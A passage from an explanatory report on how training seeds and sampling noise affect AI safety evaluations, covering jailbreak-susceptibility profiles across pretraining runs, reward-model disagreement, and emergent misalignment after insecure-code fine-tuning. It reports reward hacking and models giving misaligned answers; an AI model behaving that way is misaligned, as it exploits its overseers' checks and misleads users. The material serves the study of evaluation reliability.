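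*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two kinds of measurement noise. *Data noise* comes from the choice of test questions, and *prediction noise* comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, much of the data noise cancelled, because models of similar ability tend to get the same questions wrong. Prediction noise was then usually larger than data noise, so collecting several answers per question made the comparisons much more precise. On a test with 164 programming problems, a simple comparison of two models can detect a difference of about 11 points, whereas comparing them question by question and averaging over many answers can detect a difference of 2 to 4 points. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the relative size of the two kinds of noise could be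 different for refusals or deception.

To estimate data noise from a few answers per question, evaluators have to subtract the prediction noise left in each question's average, much as the developer in the four-run example subtracted sampling noise from the spread between runs. Wang also shows that skipping this step made the estimate wrong by 70% on a set of mathematics problems with five answers per question, and that adding more questions didn't fix the error.

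Wang's definition of prediction noise can also include variation from the training seed, which averaging more answers from one checkpoint can't reduce.

Prediction noise is especially large for agents, which take many steps and can go wrong at any of them. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three fixed models on 500 software tasks, ten times in each of twelve set-ups. Within each set-up, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even when the models always chose the most probable token, ranging from 19.8% to 25.2% for one model. Rounding differences and the timing of tools can still change a token, and attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. So if a developer trains an agent with two seeds, tests each version once and finds a difference of 3 points, prediction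 noise alone may explain it.

The same data show why evaluators have to match the error bar to the claim. In one set-up, ten repetitions had an average score of 31.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The usual standard error formula for 500 independent tasks gives 2.1 points. This figure is larger because it includes variation from the choice of tasks, and all ten repetitions used the same tasks.

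This mismatch also complicates the best-known comparison of seed variation with ordinary error bars. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in their initial weights. They list the standard deviation across seeds beside a 95% confidence interval for a single model on 14 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The standard deviation is smaller on every test, which seems to suggest that ordinary error bars are wide enough to cover the variation between seeds.

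The confidence interval figure reported by Madaan and colleagues is 1.96 standard errors, so it should be divided by 1.96 before it is compared with the standard deviation between seeds. After that correction, the seed standard deviation is larger than the standard error on 5 of the 14 tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it is 0.57 points against a standard error of 0.37, though these models were barely better than guessing on that test. The confidence interval also includes variation from the choice of questions, which the spread between seeds mostly leaves out because all ten models answered the same questions. A claim about how the training recipe performs on questions in general needs to account for both kinds of variation. Madaan and colleagues also kept the data order fixed, so their figures leave out the variation between runs that comes from changing it.

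### When retraining matters more than resampling, and when it doesn't

Some studies have measured both kinds of variation in the same models, and they don't agree on which is larger.

*The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) trained 25 image generators with different seeds and scored ten sets of images from each by FID, which measures how far the statistics of 50,000 generated images are from those of real photographs. The ten scores from one generator had an average standard deviation of 0.137, while the 25 generators' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.438, which is 3.2 times as large. Differences between training runs therefore account for about 91% of the variance in a single score. Error bars in image generation usually come from resampling one generator, so they leave out this variance.

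Another 24 generators were trained with identical seeds to check whether hardware differences caused the spread. Rounding made their weights drift apart by 5 to 6% of their size, but the standard deviation of their scores was only 0.047. The spread therefore came mainly from the seeded choices, with the initial weights, the data order and the random noise added during training each contributing.

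In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found that testing the same checkpoint twice reproduced most of the apparent disagreement between training runs. They used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on 1,023 mathematics problems with five seeds. Following a common method, they labelled a problem as hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They measured the overlap between two lists of hard problems by dividing the number of problems on both lists by the number on either. With 32 attempts per problem, the overlap was 0.751 between lists from different seeds and only 0.798 between lists from two tests of one checkpoint. The disagreement without retraining was therefore 0.202, about 81% of the 0.249 found across seeds.

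A researcher who compared only the five seeds would therefore have greatly overestimated how much they differ. Training didn't necessarily cause exactly the other 19%, because overlaps of lists don't add up the way variances do.

Differences in the amount of averaging probably explain much of the contrast. An FID score summarizes 50,000 images, so it has little sampling noise. A difficulty label is based on 32 attempts, so a problem whose true success rate is close to the 10% threshold can fall on either side of it. Most of the disagreement came from such problems. Chakma and colleagues project that two lists would need 242 attempts per problem to reach an overlap of 0.90. How much retraining matters relative to resampling depends on the test as well as the recipe, so a ratio such as 3.2 doesn't carry over from one kind of score to another.

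Reveron-Fonseca found both patterns in a single set of agents. He saved each agent's final weights and tested them three more times. For the agents with memory, noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in the success rate. He also gave each agent a yes-or-no verdict on whether it had learned the task, which required about 75% success in two consecutive tests during training. Noise accounted for 76% of the variance in that verdict, and retesting changed it for 8 of the 30 agents.

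Alignment evaluations often end in a pass-or-fail verdict, such as whether a model "shows deception" or stays under a risk threshold. If three of five runs pass and two fail, all five may have nearly the same true rate, close to the threshold. Reporting the rates along with the verdicts shows this.

Combining verdicts from several runs can make the measurement worse. The method that Chakma and colleagues examined drops a problem from the list if the model earned no reward on it in at least one run. With five runs, this left 74 problems. Dropping a problem only if all five runs earned no reward left 228, while the lists from single seeds had 145 to 150. A list of prompts that "jailbreak the model" has the same problem. As runs are added, the list grows if a prompt needs to work in any run and shrinks if it needs to work in all of them, even if the models don't change. It's safer to average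 the rates across runs first and apply the threshold once.

### Runs within runs, and the multi-bootstrap

Developers often save money by pretraining a few base models and fine-tuning each one several times. Statisticians call this a nested design, because each fine-tuning run belongs to one pretraining run. If there are $A$ base models with $B$ fine-tuning runs each, the training part of the variance of the overall average is

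$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pretraining}}}{A} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{AB}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between base models and 2 points between fine-tuning runs from the same base model, and a developer can train 100 fine-tuned models. The standard error of the mean score is 0.45 points with 25 base models and 4 fine-tuning runs from each, 0.92 with 5 base models and 20 runs from each, and 2.0 with one base model and 100 runs. In the last case, the developer can't detect the variation between base models, because the 100 scores vary only through fine-tuning. Treating them as independent runs of the whole recipe would give an estimated standard error of 0.2.

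Sellam and colleagues devised a method called the multi-bootstrap for data like these. An ordinary bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with new data by drawing from the existing data at random, with replacement, so that some items appear twice and others not at all. The multi-bootstrap does this for the runs and the test examples together:

1. Draw as many pretraining runs as there are in the experiment, with replacement.
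2. Draw as many test examples as there are in the test, with replacement, and use the same draw for every run.
3. Calculate the average score of the drawn runs on the drawn examples. If a pretraining run has several fine-tuning runs, average over all of them.
4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000). The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error of the recipe's mean.

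The method can also compare two recipes. If each model trained with the second recipe started from a model trained with the first, the evaluator draws the same runs for both, which cancels much of the variation between seeds. If the two sets of runs are unrelated, the evaluator draws from each set separately but still uses the same examples for both.

The study of gender bias in BERT shows why a comparison should account for the choice of both models and test items. Sellam and colleagues tested whether training from scratch on text with swapped pronouns reduces the bias more than adding such text at the end of pretraining. They used 25 models of each kind and 60 occupations. Training from scratch gave a bias correlation that was 0.064 lower. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when they resampled only the models and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. When they resampled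 both, it was 0.132, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Their proof that the method works assumes large numbers of both runs and examples. With few runs, the method understates the uncertainty. If the developer in the four-run example resampled the four rates, the estimated standard error would be about 1.35 points instead of 1.6, since a bootstrap in effect divides by 4 where the usual formula divides by 3. The bootstrap also can't produce a run worse than the 9% already seen. For a handful of runs, the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{S}$, with a wider interval to allow for the small number, is simpler and reflects the uncertainty better.

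### Correcting correlations for noise

A researcher with many runs may want to know whether alignment properties go together, for example whether the seeds that produce fewer refusals also produce more deception. Noise in either score hides such a relationship, because it scatters the points at random. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}}$$

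Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. A score's reliability is the share of its variance across runs that comes from real differences. We can estimate it by correlating the scores from two separate evaluations of the same checkpoints. In the four-run example, the reliability is 9.25/9.67, or 0.96. With only 100 responses per run, it would be 0.56.

When Reveron-Fonseca retested his agents, scores from the two tests correlated at 0.81 for the agents with memory and 0.70 for those without. If two alignment scores had these reliabilities, measurement noise would reduce a perfect correlation between them to about 0.75, and an observed correlation of 0.45 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.60.

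A test's reliability depends on the models being compared. A test that easily separates a small model from a large one may be nearly useless for separating runs of one recipe that differ only in seed, because those runs differ much less. A reliability estimated from a leaderboard of unrelated models will be too high for comparing seeds, and the correction for measurement noise will be too small.

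The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. If one judge model grades the same responses for both refusals and deception, its mistakes can create a correlation that the formula then inflates. The formula can't make up for a lack of runs either. With ten runs, an observed correlation of 0.45 has a 95% interval from about −0.25 to 0.84, and the correction widens that interval as it raises the estimate.

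### Inconsistency within one model

A model that misbehaves unpredictably might seem likely to vary between training runs too, but these are separate properties. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied the first. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time, and split a model's error into two parts:

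$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour on a question, and variance is how much its responses scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. They usually collected at least 30 responses per question, and found that models became more incoherent as they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

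Textbooks apply the same equation to models retrained many times, so "variance" there means variation between training runs. Hägele and colleagues state that they instead keep the model fixed and vary only the sampled response and, on some tests, the worked examples in the prompt. Their variance therefore counts as measurement noise in this section's terms.

Suppose each run of a recipe answers a question about accepting shutdown the same way every time, with half the runs always agreeing and half always resisting. Every run that resists has an error-incoherence of 0, but the seed determines whether a run agrees or resists. In a second recipe, every run agrees or resists at random with equal probability each time it is asked. Each of these models is highly inconsistent, but there is no between-run variance because they all have the same true rate of 50%. A single response from each of ten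 runs would look much the same for both recipes, while twenty responses from each run would easily tell them apart.

The bias that Hägele and colleagues measure can also include a run effect. If one checkpoint consistently gives a harmful answer, sampling more responses from it will confirm that pattern but won't show whether other runs of the recipe share the error.

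## Differences between pretraining runs

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it. They usually test safety on one checkpoint and attribute its weaknesses to its data and safety training. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues tested that assumption by asking whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, produces a model that fails on the same harmful requests.

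### Which jailbreaks work depends on the run

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection with 25 *data recipes*. A data recipe is a way of choosing, filtering and mixing the pretraining text, so it is only part of a full training recipe. For each data recipe, DataDecide has three base models, each with 1 billion weights, that differ only in their pretraining seed. Chang and colleagues produced 150 models by giving each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

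Each model then answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, for about 9.6 million responses across all models. The researchers calculated each model's *profile*, the list of its non-refusal rates on each prompt. They compared two models by correlating the models' profiles, using Spearman's formula to correct for sampling noise. A correlation of 1 would mean that prompts that work better on one model also work better on the other, in exactly the same proportions.

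| What the two models share | Correlation between profiles | Relative success of one model's most effective prompts on the other | Near-certain failures that carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Only the data recipe | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

The third column uses the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model, and gives the other model's average non-refusal rate on them divided by the first model's. The last column uses the prompts with a non-refusal rate of at least 90% on one model, and gives the share that also reached 90% on the other.

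Reordering the post-training examples hardly changed which prompts worked. A new pretraining run lowered the correlation between two models' results by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. For all 25 data recipes, the correlation was highest between models that differed only in the order of their post-training examples, lower between models from different pretraining runs, and lowest between models that also differed in their data.

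It isn't obvious whether a correlation of 0.811 is high or low. One run's profile accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the other's, and a prompt that works very well on one run will usually work on another. But some of this agreement would appear between almost any two models, because nearly all of them refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks.

Chang and colleagues could remove this shared part for 1,212 of the prompts, each of which combines one of 91 jailbreak templates with one of 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated how strong each template was and how hard each request was to refuse, then subtracted both. This left how well a particular template worked with a particular request. On these prompts, the gap between pairs of models that share a base model and pairs that share only the data rose from 0.210 to 0.525, so the runs differ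 most in which combinations of template and request work.

These differences are distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took one post-trained model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and looked for the closest profile among the other post-trained models. The closest profile came from the same run all 75 times, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. The data recipe leaves a much weaker trace in the profile than the run does. The researchers matched models from a new base model to the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases, while guessing would get two right.

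### How often jailbreaks work depends more on the data

The results are different if we ignore which prompts work and look only at a model's average non-refusal rate. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this average, the base model within a data recipe for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%.

An invented example with four prompts shows how both results can be true:

| Model | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average |
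|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe A, first run | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Data recipe A, second run | 30% | 10% | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| Data recipe B | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

The two runs of data recipe A have the same average rate, but their profiles correlate at only 0.8 because their rates on the first two prompts are swapped. The model from data recipe B correlates at 0.8 with one of them and at 0.6 with the other, or 0.7 on average. A new run on the same data therefore lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.1 on average. The average rate, however, differs only between the data recipes.

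This happens because a profile can change in ways that affect only one of the two measures. For example, adding 10 points to every rate changes the profile's average but not its correlation with any other profile, and swapping the rates on two prompts changes the correlation but not the average. In the terms of the previous section, differences in the average come mostly from run effects, because run-by-prompt interactions tend to cancel over thousands of prompts. Differences between profiles come mostly from those interactions.

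The three shares of the variance are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 12% to 70% for the data recipe, 16% to 59% for the base model and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed. The data recipe may well matter most for the average rate, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish that. By the best estimates, chance in pretraining and post-training together still accounts for half of the variance.

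### Conclusions from a single model

A researcher who wants to know which of two datasets produces safer models might train one model on each and compare them. Chang and colleagues measured how often this would give the wrong answer. For every pair of data recipes, they checked whether comparing one model from each produced the same order as comparing the averages of all six models from each. The order was reversed in 23.4% of comparisons. The rate for a newly trained model is probably a little higher, because the six-model average includes the model being tested.

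Errors are this common because the data recipes' average rates differ little relative to the uncertainty in estimating them. The averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points across recipes, while an estimate of one recipe's average from a single model has a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models reduces that standard error to 1.99 points.

Rankings of attacks are also unreliable across pretraining runs. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model 67% of the time when the two shared a base model, but only 27% of the time when the second came from a new pretraining run. This comparison overstates the problem because each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts and the top few may be nearly tied, so larger leads are a better test. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of cases on a model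 with the same base and 25.3% on a model from a new run. For leads of more than 20 points, the order reversed in 0.05% and 8.9% of cases, respectively.

A company that pretrains a replacement for its current model therefore can't rely only on its old list of successful jailbreaks. Most of them will still be worth testing, but the new model will also have weaknesses that nobody found in the old one.

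### How far these results can be trusted

Chang and colleagues used an AI judge, WildGuard, that often labels refusals as compliance. Two authors labelled several hundred responses from the 150 models by hand. They confirmed only 53% of the non-refusals WildGuard had flagged, although it missed very few real non-refusals. Correcting for these errors lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The shares of variance above already include the correction.

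The judge's mistakes could also have produced part of the main result. Two models from the same base model write very similar responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both, which would make them look more alike than they are. To check this, the two authors labelled another 1,200 responses, three from each of four models on each of 100 prompts. They did not know which model had written a response or how the judge had labelled it.

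With the human labels, the profiles of models with the same base correlated at 0.635 and those of models from different pretraining runs at 0.479, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). The judge's labels for the same responses gave a difference of 0.203. With only three responses per prompt, noise lowers all these correlations in roughly the same proportion, so the relative drop is a fairer way to compare the two sets of labels. The drop was 25% with the human labels and 26% with the judge's.

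This check makes it unlikely that the judge created the whole effect, but it covers only two base models, and the interval for the relative drop runs from 6% to 45%. The annotators also weren't independent, since one of them had registered the study's predictions in advance. Taken separately, each annotator's labels gave a positive difference (0.144 and 0.124).

A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer, especially at this size. When the researchers instead counted responses that the judge labeled harmful, the correlations for their main data recipe barely changed.

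Changing the safety data made little difference either. The gap between models that share a base model and models that share only the data recipe was 0.178 with a second set of public safety data and 0.175 with the original set. The gap was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. These figures come from one data recipe and show no steady trend, so they are a poor guide to models hundreds of times larger.

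All the models also belong to one family, and none went through reinforcement learning. The correlation of 0.984 shows that reordering the post-training examples matters little, but changing the post-training data or adding reinforcement learning could produce much larger differences between models with the same base.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

In all these comparisons, a new pretraining run also had a new seed. To test whether the seed itself matters, Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, code and data, but on their own GPUs. The initial weights were identical to the original's.

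Rounding differences made the runs diverge almost immediately. In a short test of three runs with this seed, the weights differed by a few millionths of their overall size after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of pretraining, the distance between each full rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds. The reruns still had ordinary losses and benchmark scores, so the change could not be detected from those measures.

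After post-training, profiles correlated at 0.844 on average between runs with the same seed, 0.814 between runs with different seeds and the same data, and 0.985 between runs from one shared base model. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a base model did.

Even this small benefit may be due to chance. The average for different seeds comes from three pairs of base models, whose agreement ranged from 0.793 to 0.833. The study's confidence intervals don't account for the choice of base models. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed less than runs with different seeds (0.819 against 0.851).

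The researchers also trained one model with the original's initial weights and another run's data order, and one with the reverse. Models that shared only the initial weights correlated at 0.822, as did models that shared only the data order. Models that shared neither correlated at 0.823.

Two post-trained copies fail on the same jailbreaks because they come from the same trained weights. A developer who records the seed but loses the checkpoint can't expect retraining to reproduce the same weaknesses unless the training system is bit-for-bit deterministic.

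### When small changes matter

Summers and Dinneen showed that a minimal change to one starting weight leads to a different model. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how this sensitivity changes during training. They partly trained a small image classifier, copied it, and changed the copy's weights slightly. They then trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed, so any later difference had to come from that change.

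The researchers tested whether the two networks had reached the same solution by blending their weights in different proportions and measuring the loss of each blend. If the blends have a much higher loss than either network, there is a *barrier* between the networks, and they are separate solutions.

Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through training, the researchers needed a change about 10% as large as the network's initial weights to produce a barrier. They tried to remove the barriers by reordering the units inside one network, since two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. This didn't help, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better way of matching the units might exist.

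The results fit those of Chang and colleagues, who saw that rounding had already moved the weights apart by about step 350, half a percent of the way through their pretraining run. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks are far less sensitive than new ones, which could explain why reordering the post-training examples had so little effect on which jailbreaks worked.

The only models trained from scratch were small image classifiers, so the 0.5% figure may not hold for language models. Language models were tested only in fine-tuning, where more pretraining sometimes made BERT and OLMo more sensitive to small changes.

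Late changes can matter too if they are large enough. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six branches of a language model with 1 billion weights partway through pretraining, after 49 billion tokens. Each branch trained on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics, or text about harmful requests with critiques of unsafe answers. All six then went through the same post-training.

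After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch and the safety-text branch were within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Later training that was not aimed at refusals lowered the refusal rate more in the web branch. Preference optimization for helpfulness lowered it by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety-text branch, and reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively.

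Lu and colleagues showed that two checkpoints can pass the same tests and still react differently to the next stage of training. They changed the data on purpose, so their experiment doesn't measure differences due to chance. But a developer who retrains a base model and finds the same scores before preference optimization can't assume the finished assistants will be alike.

But the effect may be negligible in full-sized training. The difference between the two branches was 9.1 points when the last 500 million tokens made up 1% of pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. The 3.0-point difference has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true difference could easily be zero. Ordinary pretraining also shuffles its data, so the last tokens are similar in content whatever the seed. The effect is probably not the main reason that seeds lead to different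 jailbreak profiles.

### Why other researchers found pretraining stable

The jailbreak results seem to conflict with *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) concluded that pretraining is largely stable. They added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of language models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for nearly all the seeds. The models' internal representations of grammar and meaning also developed in much the same way.

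Only two of the 50 runs stood out, both among the ten with 410 million weights. Their training loss suddenly jumped and their accuracy fell. Ten runs are too few to tell how common this is at that size, and the 95% interval for the rate is about 3% to 56%. A developer who watches the loss would notice a run like this, but could not have detected the different weaknesses of the jailbreak study's reruns from their losses.

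The two studies agree once we compare similar measures. Van der Wal and colleagues also checked how often models with different seeds gave the same answer to the same question, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. Models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many questions. If two models each get 70 of 100 questions right, they may disagree on as many as 60.

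In both studies, models from different runs were more alike in their averages than in their answers to individual questions. The amount of disagreement can't be compared between the studies, because kappa and a correlation between profiles are on different scales, and small models may be close to guessing on many questions. The models in *PolyPythias* had no safety training, so their stable accuracy isn't direct evidence about refusals.

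Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences between seeds on tests of gender bias but suspected the tests were unreliable. That explanation is less convincing for the MultiBERTs, where differences in bias remained after the researchers accounted for noise.

### Reward models differ too

Pretraining seeds can also affect an assistant indirectly, through the reward model that scores its responses during training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied this by pretraining T5, an older Google language model, with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion weights. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size.

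The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like their training data, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 points. They disagreed much more when choosing among new responses. In this test, a language model wrote several responses to a prompt and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. On two of the tasks, reward models with different pretraining seeds picked a different response out of 16 more than half the time. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models still agreed far more often than chance.

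The response that a reward model scores highest is often one that it overrates, so we should expect other reward models to give it a lower score. They did, and those with a different pretraining seed gave the lowest scores. Reward models with the same pretraining seed tended to overrate the same responses. The gap between same-seed and different-seed scores remained in the largest models.

As reinforcement learning trained a language model to score highly on one reward model, the reward models disagreed more about its responses, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original model was weak. Training had moved the language model towards responses unlike those the reward models had learned from. The responses it learned to produce depended partly on the seed of the reward model used to train it.

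Eisenstein and colleagues then combined the scores of five reward models. Combining models with different pretraining seeds worked better than combining models built from one pretrained model, and both worked better than using a single reward model. But neither eliminated reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. For example, assistants still overused formulaic answer formats because all five reward models scored them highly. Combining runs helps only with mistakes that vary from seed to seed.

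In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan also reported large disagreements between ten reward models that they describe as independently trained. All ten share one base, a language model with about 2 billion weights. They first trained the whole model with one output layer, or *head*, which turns the base's internal representation of a response into a score. They then added nine more heads, froze the base, and trained only the ten heads, which have 2,048 weights each.

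The ten scores for a single response had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. Under the usual model of preferences, a difference of 2 between two responses means people would prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. The score difference between two responses also varied from head to head, so the variance didn't come only from some heads scoring every response higher.

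These figures don't measure variation between pretraining runs, since there was only one. We may not learn much about fine-tuning from them either. With a frozen base, finding the best head is a simple problem that generally has one solution, so heads trained for long enough should end up nearly the same. Banerjee and colleagues trained theirs for half a pass through the data, so much of the disagreement may be left over from the heads' random starting weights.

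## Differences between fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs

Developers repeat post-training far more often than pretraining, because it costs less and one base model can serve many purposes. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the post-training seed hardly changed which jailbreaks worked, although it accounted for 19% of the variance in average non-refusal rates. Other kinds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can vary more between runs.

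### Fine-tuning one model several times

Many organisations fine-tune a finished model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two public sets of everyday questions and answers. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds, for five passes through the data. After each pass they sent the model 440 harmful requests and calculated its harmfulness score, the share of requests it fulfilled.

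This test used two temperatures, 0 and 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so testing it again gives nearly the same responses, and differences between the five models come from training. At 0.7, the model samples its responses, as it usually would for real users, so differences between the models come from both training and chance in sampling.

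The largest spread that Fraser and colleagues report is at temperature 0.7, where the five Llama models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through one of the datasets. The spread at temperature 0 appears only as bands on a chart.

The seed probably contributed to the 9-point range. If the five models had the same true rate, sampling would give their scores a standard deviation of at most 2 points on 440 requests, and the best and worst of the five would differ by less than 5 points on average. But that range was the most extreme of 20 cases (four combinations, each tested after five passes), so typical differences must be smaller. The spread at temperature 0 also describes only these 440 requests.

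The main finding, that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful, held for every combination of model and data. The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The Llama models were more harmful on average at the higher temperature, but the ranges for the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who used only one seed could have found the opposite.

Some behaviours vary much more than others within the same set of runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Some of these matrices start with random values, so the seed determined those values as well as the order of the data. Three runs that differed only in the seed had these results:

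| Seed | Average score | Answers without the requested final line | Greek share of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 3% | 100% |

With about 1,000 test questions, sampling noise can't explain a difference between 3% and 41%. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek. The training examples demonstrated Greek reasoning directly, so the seed probably had little effect on whether the models learned it.

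Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks interpreting differences between datasets and training schedules before they checked how much results varied between seeds. The best and worst seeds differed by 7.7 points, which was more than any of the differences they had been interpreting. They estimate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect their largest effect reliably.

### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

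In 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. It would be a serious concern if this effect depended on the random seed, because a company could test one fine-tuned model, find nothing wrong, and then get a misaligned model the next time it ran the same procedure.

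In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds for each. The fine-tuned models then completed each of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would", three times. A judge model scored every completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned. The effect is the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive number means the model scored lower after insecure code.

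| Model | Weights | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | one seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | one seed |
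| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | one seed |

The other seven models had effects between −1.46 and +0.35, and none became significantly worse. One of the seven has a result for only one seed.

Each p-value tests whether a single effect differs from zero, not whether the two seeds' effects differ from each other. The p-values in the last three rows therefore don't show that the models became misaligned with one seed and stayed aligned with the other.

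We can estimate this from the table's p-values, which imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. The two effects differ by 0.95, and the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{1.06^2 + 0.89^2}$, or about 1.38. The difference is only 0.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.5), so two identical models would differ by at least this much about half the time. The same calculation gives p-values of roughly 0.14 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.07 for Qwen3-30B-Base, if both seeds have similar standard errors. None of the three differences is clear evidence that the seed mattered.

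Mixed results like these can occur even if the seed makes no difference. If tests of a real effect reach significance half the time, two of them will give different results half the time.

The seed may still matter, but the evidence is in other rows. DeepSeek-V3.1's effect was significant on both seeds, but the two estimates differ by 1.36, the largest difference for any model. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct counts as unaffected, but its effects were +0.33 and −0.37. That difference has p ≈ 0.005, stronger evidence of a seed difference than for any of the three models with mixed verdicts. It isn't conclusive, since at least one of 11 models would reach a p-value this low by chance about 5% of the time. Each effect also depends on two fine-tuned models, so an unusual run on *secure* code could have caused the difference.

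The seed might also affect when misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout training and found that the models usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds. These steps are noisy because they depend on when a p-value crosses 0.05. Still, two runs that become misaligned at different times could look very different if a developer stops both at step 20.

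### Is the effect fragile?

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined whether emergent misalignment is a robust result of narrow fine-tuning or depends on details of the procedure. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, it seemed that about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to realign the model, and that it then stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice.

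The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, so its apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length, a superficial feature of the data. Rao and colleagues changed the training data rather than the seed, so the comparison doesn't measure between-run variance, but it does show how easily a researcher could attribute a difference between two runs to the wrong cause.

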